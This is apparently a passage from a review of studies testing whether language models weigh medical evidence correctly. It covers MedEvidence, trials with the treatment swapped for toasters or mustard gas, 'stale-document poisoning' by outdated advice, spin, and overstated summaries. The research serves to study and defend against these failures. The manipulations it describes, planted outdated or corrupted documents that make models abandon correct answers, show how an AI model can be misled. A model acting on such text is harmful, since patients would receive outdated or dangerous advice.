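Two doctors checked 300 answers and found a similar gap. They thought 144 left out part of the revision, and that 61 of those were also clinically wrong. The other 83 were incomplete but still consistent with the new guidance.

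The 149 changes to the strength or certainty of a recommendation are the most relevant to support labels. Qwen3 4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of its answers about these changes, compared with 5.9% for all changes together. The rate was about as high for changes to which patients a recommendation covers. It was 3.0% when a guideline had added a recommendation, partly because a new recommendation has little old content to keep. A change from "strong" to "weak" may be easy to overlook when the treatment stays the same.

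Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3 4B to give the new evidence priority. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share of complete answers rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. These results suggest that supplying the right document isn't enough to make a model replace an outdated grade. They don't measure memory, because every model had the new evidence.

### Building a better test

A test of grading should compare claims that have different grades but come from the same source and are written in the same style. Cochrane reviews are a good start because a review may grade the same treatment differently for different outcomes. A researcher could rewrite each result in the same form, such as "In these patients, this treatment reduces this outcome", and remove hedging words. The two claims about hormones and heart disease graded earlier are an even closer pair, since one is about some extra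 disease and the other is about an important amount. Tayebi Arasteh looked for pairs with nearly the same wording but different grades and found almost none in the corpus.

The test also needs false claims with strong evidence against them, such as the claim that the same hormones prevent heart disease. Without these, a model could pass by grading how likely each claim is to be true. This shortcut would work well on ordinary guidelines. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-4o-mini got 94% of American Heart Association recommendations right. Of its 158 errors, 101 were on recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion and three were on those with the strongest evidence. These are counts, not error rates, but they suggest that a model could seem to know how strong the evidence is when it is only reporting its confidence. The claims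 should leave out the results of the trials that refuted them, and the prompt should specify whether "high" means strong evidence for a claim or strong evidence either way.

Anyone who trains a probe or a model on graded claims should hold out whole topics for the final test. If claims about statins appear in both the training and test data, the probe or model can learn that statin claims tend to have high grades. Holding out a few claims at random doesn't prevent this. Every test should also include a text classifier trained on the same claims. Using equal numbers of claims at each grade would stop a model from scoring well by always giving the most common grade. Experts should also grade a sample of claims from their wording alone, to show how much anyone could know without looking up the studies.

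A similar test could ask the model what kind of support a claim has. Suppose a trial gave people vitamin A and measured only the iron levels in their blood. The correct label for "vitamin A raises iron levels" is "trial outcome", and the correct label for "vitamin A relieves tiredness from iron deficiency" is "surrogate outcome". A model that has only learned to associate vitamin A with randomised trials would give both claims the same label.

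## Testing whether a model weighs the studies it is given

A model that can't recall how strong the evidence for a claim is might still be able to judge it from the studies. Systematic reviewers routinely do this by reading the trials, looking for flaws and deciding how much anyone can conclude. Researchers can test models on the same task by putting the studies in the prompt, so that the test doesn't depend on recall. Models do much better with the studies than without them, but they tend to accept reported results uncritically, including results that a reviewer would doubt.

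### Matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEvidence, a test of 284 questions drawn from the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the same outcome with another. The model receives the abstracts or full texts of the trials that the reviewers used, but not the review itself. It must choose one of five answers: "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the results but couldn't draw a conclusion from them, and "insufficient data" means that they found little or nothing to analyse.

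| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three clinicians, about 10 minutes per question | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% |
| Answering "no difference" every time | about 33% |
| DeepSeek V3 without the studies | 32.4% |

The bottom row shows that DeepSeek V3, the best model in the test, was getting its answers from the studies. Without them it did no better than someone who always answers "no difference".

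Polzak and colleagues first released the test in May 2025 with results for 24 models, and the published version covers 25. All date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

The comparison with clinicians is also rough. The three clinicians each answered 20 questions and scored between 65% and 75%. With only 60 answers, their average could easily be off by ten points, which is about the size of their lead over DeepSeek V3. They agreed with each other only moderately (0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But for each question, at least one of them answered correctly, which suggests that the studies usually contained enough information.

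Some of the models' errors were only in formatting. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched one of the five options, so DeepSeek V3 lost a point on at least one question for putting the correct word in bold. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 45% to 63% when given three worked examples, probably in part because they showed the right format. DeepSeek V3 got slightly worse with examples.

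### Where the reviewers were uncertain

Polzak and colleagues measured each model's recall, the share of questions with a given right answer that the model got right. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where every model had poor recall. The more accurate models rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often chose "no difference" instead.

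One question was whether starting HIV drugs early raises the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in people with HIV who also have a fungal brain infection. One of two trials found no significant difference and the other found a significantly higher risk, so the model answered "higher". The reviewers answered "uncertain effect". They pointed out that very few patients had the reaction and that the confidence intervals were wide. The diagnosis can also be very subjective, and the people making it knew which treatment each patient had received, which could have influenced them.

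Another question was whether daily testing of pupils exposed to COVID-19 led to more infections than sending them home for ten days. The reviewers were uncertain, because many schools had no test results for staff and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", relying on a result for infections with symptoms although the question was about all infections. Even for infections with symptoms, the interval ran from 25% fewer to 22% more. None of the 24 models that gave usable answers got this question right.

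Confusing "uncertain effect" with "no difference" is a serious error, because it implies that the choice doesn't matter when nobody knows whether it does. Under the labels described earlier, "uncertain effect" would be "unsettled" and "no difference" would be "failed". But the answer key is not entirely reliable on this distinction, because the question writers recorded "no difference" whenever a review reported "no significant difference", and a small trial can find no significant difference without ruling out a large benefit.

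For example, one question was about closing a hole in the heart to prevent strokes. Three trials found no significant benefit in their main analyses, but one came close, and it did find a benefit when the researchers grouped patients by the treatment they actually received. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", but the answer in the key is "no difference". Reviewers usually prefer the main analysis, which keeps patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, so the model gave too much weight to the favourable result. Its cautious answer was still easier to defend than many answers that would match the key for the wrong reasons.

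The question writers also left out conclusions where reviewers saw a difference but were very uncertain about it. These would have made good test questions, because an assistant is most likely to mislead people when a striking result has weak support.

### Do models judge the quality of evidence?

Models were more accurate on MedEvidence when reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain under GRADE. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models don't discount weak studies enough. The two examples above support this, but the accuracy trend is weaker support than it seems. Most questions with the answer "uncertain effect" come from evidence of very low certainty, so a model that avoids this answer for any reason will do badly on weak evidence.

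A second result has a similar problem. DeepSeek V3 got 92% of questions right when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% when none did, but it also decided which studies agreed. It answered each question from one study at a time, and a study counted as agreeing if that answer matched the review. The result therefore partly shows that DeepSeek V3 does well on questions whose studies it interprets correctly. Two clinicians who repeated the exercise agreed with its judgements 74% of the time.

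Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to consider the quality of each study. The model first had to summarise the study's design and patients, then assign the study a level from a table ranging from reviews of randomised trials down to expert opinion. The prompt helped the five models that had done worst, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence.

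The table may have been unsuitable because it ranks studies by design. Cochrane reviews of treatments rely mainly on randomised trials, so most of the studies would rank near the top. The reviewers' doubts were about problems within trials, such as missing results and small numbers of events. A prompt based on GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating would have been a fairer test.

Some errors came from misreading statistics. In a trial of methylphenidate for tiredness in Parkinson's disease, patients on the drug improved significantly from their starting point, while the improvement in patients on placebo was not significant. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced tiredness. But the placebo group might have improved almost as much and fallen just short of significance. The reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no difference. Every model made an error on this question,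 which is easy to do when an abstract reports only the changes within each group.

### Recognising a cue and acting on it

A model could accept a weak study because it doesn't detect the weakness, or because it detects it but doesn't take it into account. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated these possibilities with 500 invented scenarios, none of them medical. In a typical one, two people disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The prompt includes their track records, in which one person was right seven times out of eight and the other four times out of eight.

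The researchers asked each model which person had the better record. In a separate conversation, they asked which location had better support. Then they swapped the two records, left everything else the same, and asked again. The effect of the swap is the change in how often the model chose the second person's answer:

effect of swap = share choosing the second answer when that person has the better record − share choosing it when the other person does

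If a model chooses the second answer in 90% of scenarios when the person who gave it has the better record, and in 30% when the other person does, the effect is 60 percentage points. The effect is 0 for a model that ignores the records and 100 for one that always follows the better record.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independent evidence | Effect of text order |
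|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |

All six models in the table identified the better record almost every time. But GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time the records were swapped, Claude Opus 4.7 in about a third of cases on balance, and Qwen3.8 27B never. Asking the models only to identify the more reliable source would have shown almost no difference between them.

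It is harder to say which model was right, and Zhang and colleagues don't score any answer to this question as correct. On a question with two possible answers, someone who is right half the time provides no information, so the other person's answer has about a 7 in 8 chance of being correct. With no other evidence, a model should always follow the person with the better track record, as GPT-6 Sol did. But each scenario also gives a trusted record of where the object was earlier in the day, and in this part of the test the two reports didn't fully identify the object. A model could reasonably distrust both reports and stay with the earlier record. When a final trusted check settled the question, nearly all the stronger models got at least 97% right.

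The columns on the right show the effects of text order and of whether the reports are independent. Text order is irrelevant to the truth, so it should have no effect, and GPT-5.4's shift of 14 points is an error. Qwen3.5 27B, which is not in the table, shifted by 44 points. Independence does matter, because two reports based on separate observations are better evidence than two reports of the same observation. The same problem arises in medicine when several articles report one trial.

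Whether sources were independent strongly affected GPT-5.4's choices but seemed to have almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol's. In another part of the test, however, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42 points depending on whether two people passed on the same observation or reported separate ones. This is probably because the scenarios behind the table's figure also varied the sources' past records, which GPT-6 Sol followed almost every time, so independence could hardly change its choice. The weight a model gives to one feature can therefore depend heavily on what else is in the prompt.

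Zhang and colleagues also varied what they call evidence quality, meaning how clearly the evidence identifies the object in question. In the weaker version, part of the binder's label is missing. The effect was small, at 4.8 points for GPT-6 Sol, 8.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 9.2 for GPT-5.4. Evidence quality in this sense doesn't include study design, so these figures don't show that models ignore the difference between a good trial and a bad one.

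### Telling a model how to weigh the evidence

Instructions had a much larger effect here than in MedEvidence. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models extra text just before the final question. One version restated the relevant facts, including each person's record. Another put the same facts in an organised list and added a general rule to consider past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the timing of events. The rule didn't specify which answer to choose.

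| Effect of swapping the records, in percentage points | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in an organised list | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised list and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The two larger models clearly could use the records but mostly had not. The rule made them rely on the records much more, while organising the facts made little difference. The smallest model hardly responded to the records in any version, although the rule did make it give more weight to independence.

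These prompts may have worked better than the one in MedEvidence because each scenario stated the sources' records as plain counts, and the added text repeated them. A model reading a trial has to notice for itself that a third of the patients are missing from the results, realise that this matters, and decide how much to lower its estimate. The Qwen results suggest a rule can help with the last step, but they provide no evidence about the first two.

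### Trials of toasters and mustard gas

The strangest test of whether models question their evidence is MedCounterFact, by Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They took 203 of the MedEvidence questions whose answers were "higher", "lower" or "no difference", and replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trial reports. The replacement was one of four kinds:

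- a made-up word, such as "blirbex";
- a real treatment, usually for some other condition;
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball;
- a poison or an illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin.

The rest of each report stayed the same, so a model might read that patients in a careful randomised trial had done well on a toxic dose of cocaine. The test covered nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. None refused to answer, and when shown the reports they mostly gave the same kinds of answers as they had for the real treatments.

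Telling the models to be sceptical and question whether claims were plausible had only a small effect. Under this prompt, replacing the treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model. Asking the models to act as an experienced clinician made no difference. When the treatment was a poison, up to 80% of answers showed no sign that anything was wrong.

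Some answers explained the problem away, including one that suggested "SIM card" might refer to a flat material that the body could absorb. Another answer calculated the difference between the "ladder" group and the standard group without comment.

The models had some capacity to doubt the claims, since they answered "uncertain" more often when they were given the question without the trial reports. Mo and colleagues also examined Qwen2.5 7B's activations as it processed a report in which "toaster" had replaced the treatment. They trained a simple probe to distinguish everyday objects from medical treatments and applied it at each mention of "toaster". After about six mentions, the activations for the word resembled those for a treatment. This didn't happen when the word appeared in random sentences from medical trials, so the change came from the account of a toaster being used as a treatment.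 The result covers only one word in one small model, but it is consistent with the pattern in the answers.

Agreeing with these reports is sometimes reasonable. The prompt asked what the studies showed, and a model can answer that correctly without believing them. "Blirbex" could be a new drug, so it makes sense to accept the trial. For 46% of the questions, the original answer was "no difference", which is plausible even when a bowling ball is compared with a placebo. It is more worrying that models treated poisons much like made-up drugs and rarely mentioned the problem, even in the written explanation the prompt requested.

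Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the reports first and added a warning about anything implausible or dangerous. In the other, the model first answered from memory and then saw its answer alongside the reports. With either remedy, the models were slightly more likely to notice a problem or express uncertainty, but still usually followed the reports. Larger models might respond better, as they did to the rule in the binder scenarios.

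### Documents that used to be right

Absurd trials are rare, but out-of-date guidance is common. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, 87 of them in medicine. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally. The researchers first asked a model for the current answer without any documents. When the model answered correctly, they asked again with a short statement of the old recommendation in the prompt, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer.

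GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly from memory, but changed its answer on 74 of them (89%) when given one sentence of outdated advice. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite error, in which models given new evidence in the prompt kept parts of the old recommendation.

How often a model switches depends heavily on what the prompt tells it to do with the document. In a separate experiment, a Qwen model abandoned 37% of its correct answers and a Llama model 30% when the prompt presented outdated documents without comment. The rates were 75% and 66% when the prompt also said to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge. A model that switches after such an instruction is partly just following it. The GPT-5.5 figure is therefore good evidence that a capable model can abandon a correct answer, but not a general estimate of how often it would do so with a neutral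 prompt.

The difficulty for a model is telling which documents still apply. Refusing to follow documents would be a poor solution, because a model whose own knowledge is out of date needs to follow current ones. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied up-to-date documents in the same format, the four open-weight models they tested followed them 97 to 100% of the time.

The researchers chose 50 recommendations with a known end date. They showed models each old document twice, changing only the stated date of the question. On one date the recommendation was still in force, and on the other it had been replaced. An ideal model would give the old answer for the first date and the new one for the second.

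Changing the date alone made little difference. But when the prompt also included the date the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched correctly in 47 cases when that date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller versions of both models improved less.

The end date helps because a document's age doesn't show whether it is still valid. Suppose a guideline from 2015 recommends a drug, and someone asks about it in 2025. Most old recommendations haven't been withdrawn, so the two dates alone are a weak reason to reject this one. Without an end date, the model has to recall that the advice changed, connect the change with the document and then act on it. If the prompt includes an end date of 2020, the model only has to compare that date with 2025.

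Experiments on the models' internal activations support this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues copied the activations at the question date from a prompt where the advice was still valid into one where it had expired. This pushed the model strongly towards the old answer, while copying the activations at the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the same components also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers. The large models seem to use a general ability to compare two values, which is useful only if the prompt contains the right values.

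The fix supplies the end date, so it shows that large models can apply one, but not that they can discover that a recommendation has ended. Someone still has to record the date. Ahmed and colleagues did not test the fix on GPT-5.5.

### When to doubt a surprising result

These studies seem to call for opposite changes. A model should let outcome data overrule its own estimate of what is plausible. For example, a model trained on all the cardiology textbooks of 1988 would probably have predicted that encainide and flecainide save lives, and it should have changed its answer after reading the results of CAST. But a model given a report of a successful trial of mustard gas should rely on what it learned in training instead. Training a model to resist documents that contradict what it has learned might protect it from the mustard gas report but also make it reject CAST.

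Bayes' theorem, applied earlier to persuasive explanations, also shows when to doubt a trial report. A larger trial is less likely to give a false result by chance, but its size does much less to rule out fraud, a mix-up in the data or a corrupted document, which limits how much any single report can prove.

Suppose a treatment that works would always produce a convincing report, and one that doesn't work would produce one 1 time in 1,000, for any of these reasons. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000:

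| Chance that the treatment works, before the report | Chance after the report |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |

A reader should therefore accept a convincing report of something unlikely, unless the claim is even less likely than a false report. CAST's result was surprising, but few cardiologists could have put the chance of harm near as low as 1 in 1,000, since drugs often have unexpected effects. A reader should doubt a report that a toaster lowers blood pressure, because a corrupted document is much more likely.

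A model should also base its starting probability on the record of similar treatments and the results of other studies, more than on whether it can think of a mechanism. Patients took aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieved pain, so the lack of a known mechanism is a weak reason to reject a trial. A mechanism the model does think of is also weak evidence for a claim, as the drug–gene predictions showed.

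Much of the conflict disappears when a model's doubts come from outcome data outside the prompt. Doctors know that mustard gas is harmful because of what happened to people exposed to it, and a model that rejects the altered trial for this reason is still relying on outcome data. The same is true when a model rejects an old recommendation because it remembers a later trial. Rejecting CAST would have been different, because the case against its result consisted of a mechanism and a surrogate outcome.

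Some cases remain difficult, such as a well-run trial of a treatment that contradicts accepted physiology. Mo and colleagues leave open when an assistant should follow the evidence and when it should question it. An assistant can still be useful without settling this, by reporting what the trial found and separately explaining why it doubts the result. A reader who disagrees with the doubt still has an accurate account of the trial.

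### What a sound test would reward

A good test would change one feature of a set of studies at a time and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. Zhang and colleagues used this design for their scenarios, and it would work for real trials if reviewers graded each version. For example, a test could start with a large, blinded trial in which a drug reduced deaths, and then make these changes:

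| Change to the documents | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Cut the number of patients to a tenth but keep the percentages | Lower the strength for imprecision |
| Remove the results of a third of the treated patients, with no reason given | Lower the strength for risk of bias |
| Replace deaths with a blood test | Change the kind of support to "surrogate outcome" |
| Add a second article about the same patients | No change |
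| Put the articles in a different order | No change |
| Remove the explanation of how the drug works | Little or no change |
| Add a larger trial that found no benefit | Reconsider the result and its strength |
| Replace the drug with a household object | Report what the text says, and warn that it is probably corrupted |

The rows that call for no change are as important as the others, because a model that lowers its grade whenever anything looks different would pass a test made only of flaws. The test also needs plenty of strong studies, since a model that always answers "uncertain" would do well on weak ones.

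The test should include both surprising but sound trials, like CAST, and reports that deserve suspicion, like the toaster trial. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that believes everything gets half the items right, and so does one that rejects anything implausible. To do better, a model has to look for the reasons behind a result. The surprising trials should also be newer than the model's training data, so that it can't recall the results.

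A model should get full credit only if it gives the right reason for its grade. Reviewers doubted the HIV trials because there were few events and the diagnosis was subjective. A model that answered "uncertain" only because the two trials disagreed would have missed both problems. Asking for the reason would also help show whether a model overlooked a flaw or noticed it but gave it too little weight.

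For some questions, later research can provide a better answer key than reviewers' opinions. A researcher could give models the early trials of a treatment and ask for the probability that a later, much larger trial would confirm the benefit. Once that trial's results were available, the researcher could calculate a Brier score, which would penalise a model for trusting weak studies too much or dismissing strong ones.

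## Checking summaries and advice for overstated support

A model can judge a set of studies correctly and still overstate their findings when it writes a summary or gives advice. MedEvidence would miss this, because it only lets models choose from five fixed answers. In prose, changing one verb can make a weak finding look strong, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell.

### Five ways to overstate a finding

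An overclaim presents a claim as better supported than it is. The five changes of wording below do this, each by making a different part of the support label wrong. The example sentences are invented, except the one about flecainide.

| Change | Before | After | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a hedge | This drug may prevent strokes. | This drug prevents strokes. | Strength looks higher |
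| Turning an association into a cause | Daily walking was associated with less diabetes. | Daily walking prevents diabetes. | An observational outcome looks like a trial outcome |
| Widening the population | The drug reduced deaths among men under 65 with heart failure. | The drug reduces deaths in heart failure. | A high grade carries over to people nobody studied |
| Replacing a surrogate outcome with the real one | Flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats. | Flecainide prevented sudden deaths. | A surrogate outcome looks like a trial outcome |
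| Filling a gap with a mechanism | No trial has tested whether this supplement prevents dementia. | This supplement prevents dementia by reducing inflammation in the brain. | "Never tested" looks like "supported" |

Real summaries often change a finding in several ways at once. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial of dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract concluded that the drug, taken once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar in this group. The summary left out the doses, the time limit and the placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the conclusion.

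Sometimes the overstated claim is already in the source. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) reports that 31% of 81,132 conclusions in abstracts contained a causal claim. Some of those claims may have been justified, but a summary that copies an unjustified one word for word misleads the reader even though it matches the abstract. A checker therefore needs to see a study's methods and results as well as its conclusion.

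### Summaries that are broader than the original

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full medical articles. They called a conclusion broad if it did any of three things:

- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- reported the result in the present tense, as a general fact, instead of saying what happened in the study;
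- recommended an action.

The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. For the summaries in the right-hand column, the prompt also included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
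| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and overall it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may prompt it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they didn't test this. Setting the randomness of the models' output to zero lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

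They also compared three of the models with the experts who summarise articles for Journal Watch. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the experts' (3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which slightly overstates the result because odds grow faster than probabilities. If 20% of the experts' summaries were broad, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' were, which is less than three times as many.

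Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That is reasonable for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave broad conclusions for 40 abstracts and ChatGPT-4.5 for 41, both about twice the rate in the originals. These results are practically the same, even though only ChatGPT-4.5's differed significantly from the originals.

The count also includes some harmless changes. One original said that coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader statements were justified. Their figures are good evidence that these models broadened conclusions when asked only to summarise, but don't measure how often the broader summaries would mislead a doctor.

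More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that models made claims sound more certain even when the rewritten text was about as long as the original, so the need to save space can't be the whole explanation. The certainty also grew over repeated paraphrases, which matters when one model summarises a paper, another summarises the summary, and a third uses the result to answer a patient. The evidence for ChatGPT-5 is less direct. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how people and models interpret general statements about research, and advises caution in using ChatGPT-5 for summaries. Its results raise the possibility that models overuse such statements because they overestimate how credible the statements are.

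### Spin in trial abstracts

Researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for example by emphasising a favourable secondary result when the main one was disappointing. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that, in a sample of trials with no significant main result, about 60% of abstracts contained spin. They tested whether 22 models could recognise spin and whether it changed how the models judged a treatment.

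The test used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had no significant main result. In an earlier study, Boutron and colleagues had rewritten each abstract without spin, hidden the treatments' names and asked experts how beneficial the treatment would be. Yun and colleagues asked the models the same question, with answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But spin raised every model's estimate of the benefit more than it had raised the experts' estimates, even for the models that were best at detecting it.

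| Who judged, and how | Extra benefit credited to the version with spin |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.71 points |
| Models, asked only about benefit | 3.38 |
| Models, shown their own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 |
| Models, told correctly whether there was spin | 1.94 |
| Models, asked to look for spin and then judge | 1.14 |

This resembles the result in the binder scenarios, where models could identify the more reliable source and still not rely on it. Having the models look for spin immediately before judging the benefit helped more than giving them the correct verdict. Looking for spin was less effective on a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields. Giving the correct verdict worked best on this second set, lowering the effect from 1.99 points to 1.05, but nobody will have that verdict in practice, and the models' own verdicts did not help.

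Some of the effect may be justified, because the two versions didn't always report the same numbers. For one trial of a cervical examination, the abstract with spin gave a favourable result for women with mildly abnormal tests (14.4% against 11.4%), while the rewritten version gave the result for everyone, which was not significant. Even a careful reader would think slightly better of the treatment after reading the first version. But the experts read the same pairs and were much less affected, so the different numbers are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

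The rewritten abstracts were not always accurate either. One trial compared how quickly breast cancer progressed on two treatments. The rate on the new treatment was 0.92 times the rate on the old one, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The original abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective", and the rewritten one that it was "not more effective". The data are compatible with anything from 26% slower progression to 14% faster, so they establish neither conclusion. Under the labels used here, the claim that the new treatment works better is "trial outcome, unsettled".

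Spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three models rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher after reading simplified versions of the abstracts with spin. No patients rated the treatments, and the three models were themselves susceptible to spin, so the effect on people is unknown.

### Detecting exaggeration automatically

Wright (2022) argues in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* that the usual problem in science reporting is a subtle change in what a study found, so checking whether a claim is true, as ordinary fact-checking software does, is the wrong test. Wright instead proposes finding the passages in two texts that describe the same finding and measuring how the information changed.

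One way to measure the change is to place both sentences on a scale of claim strength. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* describes a classifier with four levels:

1. no claim about a relationship;
2. a correlation, such as "linked with";
3. a qualified causal claim, such as "may reduce";
4. a causal claim, such as "reduces".

If the source is at level 2 and the summary is at level 4, the summary is exaggerated. Comparing levels works well for finding dropped hedges and associations that become causes, but it can't detect the other three changes in the table of overclaims. For example, "flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats" and "flecainide prevented sudden deaths" are both at level 4. So are a claim about men under 65 and the same claim about everybody.

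The scale is also hard to apply. Wright found that direct causal claims were the hardest to classify in health press releases. English has many ways to imply a cause without an obvious causal verb, as in "coffee drinkers can cut their risk of stroke" or "swap butter for olive oil to protect your heart". Wright's classifiers predate the widespread use of ChatGPT, so current models may well do better.

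Comparing overall meaning can miss overstated claims. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, the paraphrases became more certain but still scored as highly similar to their sources on the usual automatic measure, because changing "may" to "is" changes little else in a sentence. Average certainty is also a poor measure. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) defines overclaiming as overstating a claim's scope, exclusivity or certainty, and notes that no dedicated metric for it exists. The paper partly relies on a tool that scores each sentence's certainty from 1 to 6 and averages the scores. An answer with nine sentences at 3 and one at 6 would average only 3.3, though the sentence at 6 could be the dangerous one. The tool also can't tell whether certainty is justified.

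*Possible or Definite?* (2026) checks each uncertain finding, such as "possible pneumonia", separately. Suppose the source notes contain 100 of these, and a model leaves out 20, keeps the same uncertainty for 56, states 16 as definite, makes 4 somewhat more certain and makes 4 less certain. Of the 80 it keeps, it preserves the uncertainty in 70% and removes it in 20%. The share of findings kept has to be reported too, since a model could get a perfect score by leaving out every finding it might get wrong.

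Another approach is to give a model a checklist. The one in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions about certainty, including whether the summary presents a hypothesis or preliminary finding as an established fact. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that retrieves the relevant passages from the body of a paper and scores how far a claim exceeds them. It could therefore catch an abstract that overstates the paper's results. They built it from machine-learning papers, so it would need a separate test on medical ones.

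Overclaims may be hardest to detect when a text offers a mechanism in place of evidence about outcomes, because every sentence can be true. For example, a passage written in 1988 might have read: "Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death. Flecainide suppresses them. Doctors therefore prescribe it to protect their patients." Each sentence was accurate, so a checker that took them one at a time would approve all three. The overclaim is the implication that the drug does protect patients. To catch it, a checker has to list the outcomes that the text leads readers to expect, look for a study that measured each one, and flag any outcome that has no such study.

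### Answers to leading health questions

A summary can be compared with its source, but to check a chatbot's advice, the checker has to find the evidence as well. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues did this by hand for an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they put 50 questions to each of five publicly available chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok) in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

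HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that experts rated 49.6% of 250 chatbot answers as problematic, with 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The researchers called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a person without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots nearly always sounded certain, added few caveats, and refused to answer only twice.

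BMJ Group also says that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That figure is probably its count of all problematic answers. If all 29 were highly problematic, the other four chatbots would have had only 20 such answers between them, yet the audit found no significant difference in overall quality among the five.

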